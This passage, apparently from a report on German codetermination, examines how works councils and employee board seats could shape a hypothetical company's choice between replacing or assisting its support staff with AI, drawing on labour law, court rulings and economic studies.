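The works council can bring in an expert at the company's expense to judge whether the supplier's claims are realistic. Section 80(3) treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so management can no longer reply that the council does not need one. However, Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* points out that the two sides must still agree on the appointment. They could spend weeks arguing about who the expert should be and what to pay.

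#### Monitoring

Section 87(1) no. 6 requires the works council's consent to technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Since the 1970s, the Federal Labour Court has applied this to technology that is capable of monitoring them, whatever the employer intends. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the employers' association Südwesttextil, accepts that AI systems therefore regularly need consent.

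Option B would almost certainly need consent, because software that suggests answers during a call could also record how long each employee takes and how often they ignore a suggestion. Under Option A, the software talks to callers by itself, so there is no employee to monitor. It would need consent only if it also collected information about staff, for instance by logging how the remaining 150 employees handled the calls it passed to them.

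The works council thus has more control over tools for existing staff than over software that replaces them. It can still bargain over Option A. If the company needs consent for the call logs to start the system in March, the works council could offer it in return for fewer job cuts. A conciliation committee deciding about the logs could restrict how managers use them, but could not forbid the job cuts.

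If management switched on the logging without the works council's consent, the council could ask a labour court to stop it. Covington warns that a court might also rule that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

#### Choosing who leaves

The company would have to choose which 250 people to dismiss. German law generally requires it to consider employees' age, length of service, dependants and any severe disability. If management uses general guidelines to weigh these factors, such as a points system, section 95 requires the works council's consent to them. Section 95(2a) applies the same rule when management uses AI to draw up the guidelines.

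When new technology leaves employees without the skills for their jobs, the works council also has a say over training. If it cannot agree with management, the conciliation committee decides. Under Option B, the works council could therefore insist that the company train support staff properly to use the AI tools. Under Option A, this right would mainly help the 150 who stayed.

#### Job cuts and compensation

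Before it closes most of the support centre, management must negotiate with the works council over two agreements. One, called a reconciliation of interests, covers whether, when and how to make the change. The works council might ask management to halve the job cuts, or to run a year's trial before any dismissals. The conciliation committee can mediate but cannot impose this agreement, so the works council cannot veto Option A.

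The works council can delay the plan, though. If management started dismissing people without seriously trying to reach an agreement with the council, the dismissed employees could claim compensation under section 113. Some labour courts would also order the company to wait, although Covington calls such injunctions controversial. If the company had already paid for the software and still had to replace it after five years, each month of delay would cost about €1.2 million in lost savings. A seven-month delay would eliminate Option A's advantage over an Option B that started on time. Management might reasonably pay the staff more to get an agreement sooner.

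The other agreement is the social plan, which compensates employees for what they lose. The conciliation committee can impose one, but if a change consists only of job cuts, a workplace of 400 must dismiss at least 60 people before it can do so. Option A requires far more dismissals than that. The committee must consider the employees' chances of finding other work, but must not put an unreasonable financial burden on the company or endanger the remaining jobs. Companies in their first four years are generally exempt from imposed social plans, so many AI start-ups could replace their own staff without having one imposed.

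German companies often start from half a month's pay for each year of service when they calculate severance. A support worker who earned €3,500 a month and had been there for ten years would get €17,500, and 250 such workers would cost the company about €4.4 million. The finance department's cost for Option A would already include some of this as severance pay.

In the original example, each dismissed worker lost €20,000 that severance did not cover. If the social plan paid all of it, Option A's value would fall by €5 million, to €10.9 million, which is still more than Option B's. Option B would become more profitable only if compensation exceeded the original severance by more than about €31,600 a person. A social plan can therefore make the workers' loss a cost to the company, but it probably would not save their jobs in this case. It also does not help callers who lose time to the new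 system, because the works council represents only employees.

#### Dismissals

Management must consult the works council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council then has a week to object, for example because the company could retrain the employee or offer another job. Management can still dismiss the employee, but an employee who challenges the dismissal in court can usually insist on staying in work until the case ends if the council's objection is valid. A company that dismissed 250 people while advertising similar jobs elsewhere in the business could have to keep employing dozens of them for months.

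### ChatGPT on private accounts

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court gave one of the first German rulings on works councils and generative AI. A global manufacturer of medical technology had let its employees use ChatGPT for work through private accounts they paid for themselves, and had published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked the court for an interim order to ban ChatGPT and similar tools and have the guidelines taken down, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

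The court refused, holding that the works council had no right of consent under the rules on employees' conduct, monitoring or health protection. Bird & Bird says the monitoring claim failed because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser, so the court saw no risk of surveillance. The employer did not run the accounts and could not look up what an employee had typed into them.

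The Hamburg ruling would not help the telephone company much. Under Option B, the company would buy the tools, require staff to use them and connect them to its customer records. Managers could probably see who had used them and how. Südwesttextil mentions the ruling but still advises its members that AI systems that could monitor staff generally need consent. The ruling also came from a court of first instance in an urgent procedure, so other courts need not follow it. It may also encourage employers to leave staff on private accounts, where the company has less control over confidential data.

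In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court decided a case closer to that of a call centre. Employees in a clothing shop used headsets to talk to each other, and supervisors could listen in. The system recorded nothing, but the court held that it was subject to codetermination because it could monitor staff. The right belonged to the company's central works council, not the shop's council. If the telephone company introduced one AI system at all its support centres, its central works council would probably also be the one to negotiate over it.

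More recent cases concern workers who get their instructions from an app. Regional labour courts ruled in 2024 and 2025 that food couriers and similar workers could not elect a separate works council for a delivery area without its own managers. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that the court in Cologne did not accept instructions from an app as a substitute for local management. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court confirmed that such an area needs enough organisational independence to count as a workplace or an independent part of one, according to a press release quoted by the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026).

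The couriers may still be able to vote for a works council at a larger site that manages their area. But that council may be in another city and know little about their work. So a company that replaces local managers with software could make it harder for employees to elect the works council that has to agree to the software.

### Agreements on AI

When management and a works council agree on how to use AI, they usually sign a works agreement. It binds the employer and gives employees rights that they cannot waive without the council's consent. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but its terms on matters such as monitoring continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. A company that agreed in January to keep call logs out of performance reviews could not simply give notice in April and start using the logs in July.

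Companies rarely publish these agreements. Haipeter and colleagues (2024) describe Deutsche Telekom's rules on AI as an internationally recognised example and report that its group works council's participation had important effects. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), published by the German digital industry association Bitkom, is a guide for companies drafting their own agreements. Bitkom puts the share of companies using AI at 36 per cent, so many works councils have probably not had to negotiate about it yet.

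For Option B, an agreement might contain four promises:

- managers may not use the software's records to rate individual employees;
- employees may reject the software's suggestions without giving a reason;
- the company will train everyone before the software goes into use;
- the company will not dismiss anyone because of the software for two years.

A conciliation committee could impose the ban on using the records and decide what training to provide. It might also impose the rule on rejecting suggestions if it treated that rule as a limit on monitoring. It could not impose the guarantee against dismissals, which matters most to the support staff. The company would have to agree to that, perhaps because it wanted to start using the software quickly.

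### The dispute over reform

The German government wants to keep codetermination but make it faster and easier for employers to introduce AI. It expects employers' associations and unions to propose how, according to Covington. In September 2026 the main employers' federation, the BDA, asked for deadlines on negotiations and the right to act alone provisionally in urgent cases. Its president, Rainer Dulger, said jobs are also at risk when companies lose orders and put off digitalisation. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's report contains no figures on how often works councils cause such delays.

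The metalworkers' union IG Metall wants to strengthen works councils instead, arguing that they protect employees' health and rights (Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026)). In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the union federation DGB had already called for clearer codetermination rules on AI. Klengel argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI but that rules covering more than one company will be essential. Klengel directs a labour law institute linked to the unions, but the low number of works councils supports the argument, because stronger rights for the councils would not help the two-thirds of private-sector employees who have none.

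In December 2026 the BDA and the DGB agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI, but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). The government will therefore have to choose between their proposals or develop its own. If it adopted the BDA's plan for restructurings, the telephone company could go ahead with Option A once a negotiation deadline had passed, and the works council could only review the decision afterwards. The council would lose much of its power to delay, its main means of bargaining over the job cuts.

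## What codetermination has been found to change

Economists have tested the employers' claim that codetermination slows companies down and the unions' claim that it protects employees, mainly by studying employees' seats on company boards. Recent studies find that these seats have little effect on wages or profits and do not discourage investment. However, an older study found that companies were worth much less to shareholders when employees held half the seats. Works councils are harder to study because employees decide whether to elect one.

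### Companies founded before and after August 1994

Companies with employees on their boards are usually larger and more unionised than companies without, so differences between the two groups may not be caused by the board seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) uses a German reform to make a better comparison. Until 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of its supervisory board seats. The reform kept this rule for existing companies but dropped it for those registered from 10 August 1994 onwards, unless they grew beyond 500 employees. The paper compares companies registered shortly before that date, which still have employees on their boards, with similar ones registered shortly after, which usually have none.

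The parties agreed on the cut-off date as a political compromise only weeks before the law passed, so founders had little chance to plan around it, and the researchers found no sign that founders had delayed registering. The researchers compared stock corporations registered in the two years before the date with those registered in the two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

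Estimates of how much employee seats raised pay range from 0.4% to 2.3%, depending on the method, and none was clearly different from zero. The main comparisons rule out a rise of more than about 4%, or €140 a month for a support worker who earns €3,500. Pay was no more equal within companies that had employee seats than within those that didn't. Employees left their jobs at about the same rate in both groups, and they received about the same share of the gain when their company became more productive.

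An earlier version, *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019), reported that employee seats reduced outsourcing, but that effect shrank towards zero in the later version, which used a smaller sample linked to social security records. The study therefore gives little reason to expect employee directors to stop the telephone company from outsourcing its customer support. The study also mostly covers small companies. Fewer than 7% of the newer stock corporations ever reached 500 employees.

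### Why the effect on investment matters

Economists who opposed employee board seats predicted that companies would invest less because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company can buy a machine for €10 million that will bring in €12 million and has almost no resale value. Once the company has paid for it, employees with enough power could demand €3 million of the income as higher wages. That would leave the owners with €9 million, less than they spent, so owners who expected this would not buy the machine.

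In 1979, Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the argument to codetermination. They predicted that workers who gained control of a company would begin "eating it up", and that the country's capital stock would shrink.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with employee seats had, if anything, more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, equipment and patents. Their four estimates range from 56% to 80% more. Two are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the other two only at the 10% level. The estimates for total fixed assets are about as large but not significant. The study is therefore much better evidence against a large fall in investment than for a rise of any particular size. Employment was no lower in these companies, so they do not seem to have bought the extra equipment to replace people.

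Here, companies whose shareholders had to share the board with employees accumulated more capital of their own, although critics often blame shareholder control for the accumulation of capital. Employees receive no dividends, but a new machine may keep their workplace open for another ten years. Berthold Huber, an employee representative on Siemens' supervisory board, said in 2004 that codetermination opposed short-term shareholder interests and aimed to protect the company through investment and innovation.

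It is unclear whether shareholders' wealth also grew. The study found no effect on profits but had no data on dividends or the companies' value. Employee directors may have made companies more patient. They may also have helped managers expand the companies with cash that shareholders would have preferred to receive, as managers did at the oil companies Jensen described.

### What shareholders lose when employees hold half the seats

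The best-known evidence that codetermination costs shareholders money comes from Gorton and Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004). It compared large listed companies in which employees held half the supervisory board seats with those in which they held a third, and found that the first group traded at a 31% discount to the second.

An earlier version, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000), explains the method, and its 2002 revision puts the discount at 26%. The paper covers 902 yearly observations of large non-financial companies between 1989 and 1993. Gorton and Schmid measured value by the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a company's equity divided by its value in the accounts. Companies get half-employee boards because they have more than 2,000 employees, so Gorton and Schmid had to separate the board's effect from that of size. They used a flexible curve to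 attribute as much of the difference in value as possible to size, and attributed part of the remainder to the board.

Companies where employees held half the board seats also employed more people and paid more in wages for each mark of sales. They carried more debt too, and Gorton and Schmid suggest that shareholders used it to keep cash away from employees.

If giving employees half the board seats destroyed a quarter or more of a company's value, owners would try hard to stay below the threshold of 2,001 employees. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) notes that several studies have looked for an unusual number of companies just below the threshold and found none. It also cites a study of court rulings on codetermination at individual companies, which found no effect on share prices. The lack of clustering is good evidence about companies with around 2,000 employees,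 but weaker evidence about a manufacturer with 50,000, which could not get below the threshold without breaking itself up.

The German results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Gorton and Schmid compared large listed companies where workers held half the board seats with those where they held a third, and measured company value. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied mostly small companies, comparing those where workers held a third of the seats with those where they held none, and measured wages and capital. Their design is also more convincing, because a company's registration date in 1994 was a matter of chance, while having 2,000 employees was not. The period Gorton and Schmid studied also includes German reunification, which may have affected large employers differently from smaller ones.

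Both results could be right. Suppose a company has €100 million of equity in its accounts and investors value it at €150 million. If it spends €50 million of profit on projects worth only €25 million, instead of paying it out, its equity rises to €150 million and its market value to €175 million. The company has 50% more capital, but its market-to-book ratio has fallen by 22% and its shareholders are €25 million poorer than if it had paid out the profit. Neither study shows that this happened, but the possibility means that higher investment doesn't prove shareholders gained.

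Older research was inconclusive overall. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer cite a survey of 30 studies of employee seats on German boards, of which 10 found that companies did better, 11 found no effect and 9 found that they did worse. In *Worker Directors* (2009), Addison and Schnabel concluded from the existing research that employees can be useful monitors of managers, but that their best share of seats is probably below half.

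### Finland, Norway and France

Finland has one of the mildest forms of board representation. Since 1991, employees of companies with at least 150 staff have been able to ask for a say in management. Most companies agree on an advisory council. If the two sides cannot agree, employees get a fifth of the seats on whichever board or management group the company chooses. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below 150 employees before and after the law took effect.

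Labour productivity rose by about 7% and profit margins did not change. Employees were no less likely to move to another job, but about 14% fewer became unemployed or left the workforce. If that figure applied to Option A, the plan to replace 250 support staff with AI, about 35 of them would keep their jobs. That estimate is probably too high, because the Finnish companies were going through a deep recession. Their employee representatives could talk managers out of some dismissals prompted by a temporary fall in sales, whereas a company that replaces people with software does not expect to need them again.

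*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed people in Norway who changed jobs. Those who moved to a company with employee directors earned more, and their pay depended less on how well the company was doing. But these companies were also larger and more unionised. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that the gains disappear once they account for both differences, which means the board seats did not cause the pay rise.

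French employers and unions get on much worse than their Finnish or German counterparts, so France is a useful test of whether board seats work only where relations are already friendly. A 2015 law extended employee directors to companies with at least 1,000 staff. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compares companies around that threshold before and after the change. The before-and-after comparison helps separate the law's effects from those of an older redundancy rule that applies at the same size.

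| | Germany | Finland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the law | One-third rule dropped for new stock corporations, 1994 | Right to representation from 150 employees, 1991 | Employee directors from 1,000 employees, 2015 |
| Pay | No clear effect | Slightly higher, barely significant | Generally no effect |
| Job security | No clear effect | Fewer involuntary departures | Fewer departures and fixed-term contracts |
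| Company | More fixed assets per worker, same profit | Higher productivity, same profit margin | No harm found |

French companies may have escaped harm because employee directors had limited access to board committees, where directors do much of their detailed work. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found this limited access when studying an earlier law, from 2013. It also found that having employee directors made no significant difference to performance.

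Comparisons between companies would miss any benefit or harm that codetermination spread across a whole economy. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer therefore studied ten reforms in European countries between the 1960s and the 2010s, comparing each country with a weighted mix of others that had not changed their laws. They found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or labour's share of income. These estimates are imprecise, and governments often passed the reforms during a crisis and alongside other laws.

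### Works councils and robots

Studies link German works councils to clearer results than board seats. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer report that workplaces with a council dismiss fewer people and lose fewer to other employers. Wages are slightly higher and more equal, and investment is no lower. Newer studies also tend to find higher productivity. These findings are mostly correlations, and employees may find it easier to elect a council at a company that is already stable and well run.

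Job security for current staff can make it harder for job seekers to find work. Some German and Finnish evidence suggests that companies with workplace representatives hire less, although another German study found that employment at such companies grew faster.

Germany installed industrial robots early and in large numbers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) examines their effects there from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but business services gained enough jobs to make up for it. Workers in industries that bought many robots were no more likely to be displaced than other manufacturing workers. Most stayed with their employer, and many changed occupation there. The lost jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken. Works councils might be expected to have roughly this effect, since they represent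 employees and not applicants, but strict dismissal laws could also have caused it.

*Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, by Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, compares what happened when robots were introduced in workplaces with a works council and in workplaces without one. Existing employees were more likely to keep their jobs if there was a council. The difference mostly vanished when labour was scarce, presumably because employers then wanted to keep their staff anyway, but older workers benefited even then. Councils did not prevent companies from buying robots, and companies with councils provided more training when the robots arrived.

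Works councils may still slow down other technology. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) used a 2016 survey and found that German workplaces with a council had less digital equipment than similar workplaces without one. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage the technology. A council's attitude may therefore depend on whether a machine takes over only the unpleasant part of a job or all of it.

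The robot studies probably overstate how many support centre workers a works council could keep employed. A car factory that buys a welding robot still needs people to maintain it, check its work and assemble the rest of the car, so a works council can press for retraining for particular jobs. Option A would cut the support centre from 400 jobs to 150. The council could ask for training, but most of those trained would have to find work elsewhere in the company or outside it.

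### Why board seats change so little

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, call codetermination a moderate institution and give several reasons for its limited effects. The simplest is that shareholders' directors can nearly always outvote employees' directors, even where employees hold half the seats, because the chair has a casting vote. Surveys suggest employee representatives also have little informal power over large decisions. Fewer than 5% of Finnish employee representatives on boards believed they could affect company strategy, and 15% believed they could affect wages. Representatives in several countries said managers consulted them about layoffs and then often went ahead regardless.

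This explanation fits the results on wages and strategy well, but it fits less well with the higher investment in Germany and the higher productivity in Finland. Employee directors may achieve those by passing on information, which they can do without a majority. For example, a director who answers customer calls could tell the board that an AI supplier's demonstration left out the questions customers ask most.

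Union strength does not seem to be the main reason that employee directors have little effect on pay. German unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum pay for whole industries, which might leave employee directors with little to add. But board seats should then raise pay more in industries where fewer companies are bound by such agreements, and Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found an effect close to zero there too. Unions have also campaigned for board seats for decades, which would be odd if they thought the seats duplicated their own work.

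Managers may also involve employees even when no law requires it. In a 2013 European survey, just under half the managers at workplaces without formal representation said employees had been directly involved in the most important recent decision. At workplaces with representation, 60% said the representatives had been involved. The gap is small, although managers used to dealing with representatives may have a stricter idea of what involvement means.

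Another possibility is that employees and shareholders usually want much the same thing from a company. Employee directors owe their duty to the company, and German supervisory boards usually vote unanimously. In interviews, representatives said they generally accepted managers' plans because they thought the company's interests were also their own. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* describes most codetermination today as amicable. Many executives also seem comfortable with it. In one survey, 71% of German executives opposed abolishing one-third employee representation, though they were less supportive of giving employees half the seats.

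Interests shared by shareholders and employees would explain why employee board seats were associated with higher investment. For most of the period these studies cover, a company that grew needed more people, or at least kept the ones it had, so growth gave shareholders a larger business and made employees' jobs safer.

### When the investment replaces the voters

AI could separate those interests, because a company might grow while needing fewer employees. None of the board studies covers a company that used AI to replace much of the workforce that elects its directors, so the effect on codetermination has to be inferred.

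At the telephone company, Option A would dismiss 250 of the 3,000 employees who elect the employee directors. If the company passed on a tenth of the €14 million yearly saving to the other 2,750, each would get about €500 a year. Employee directors who wanted to be re-elected could reasonably vote for Option A and bargain over how to share the saving. The interests of shareholders and most employees would still be aligned, at the expense of the support staff.

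At the support centre, however, the 250 workers make up five-eighths of the works council's electorate, so a council that accepted their dismissal without opposing it would probably lose the next election. On this reasoning, the works council is more likely than the supervisory board to resist when AI threatens one department, and conflict would arise on the board only if AI threatened most of the company at once.

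By then employees might have fewer board seats. If AI eventually replaced 1,500 of the company's 3,000 employees, the rest would be entitled to a third of the seats instead of half, and if only 500 remained, usually to none. Companies do not seem to have stayed small in the past to avoid employee directors, so few would automate for that purpose, but they could still lose those directors as a side effect of cutting costs.
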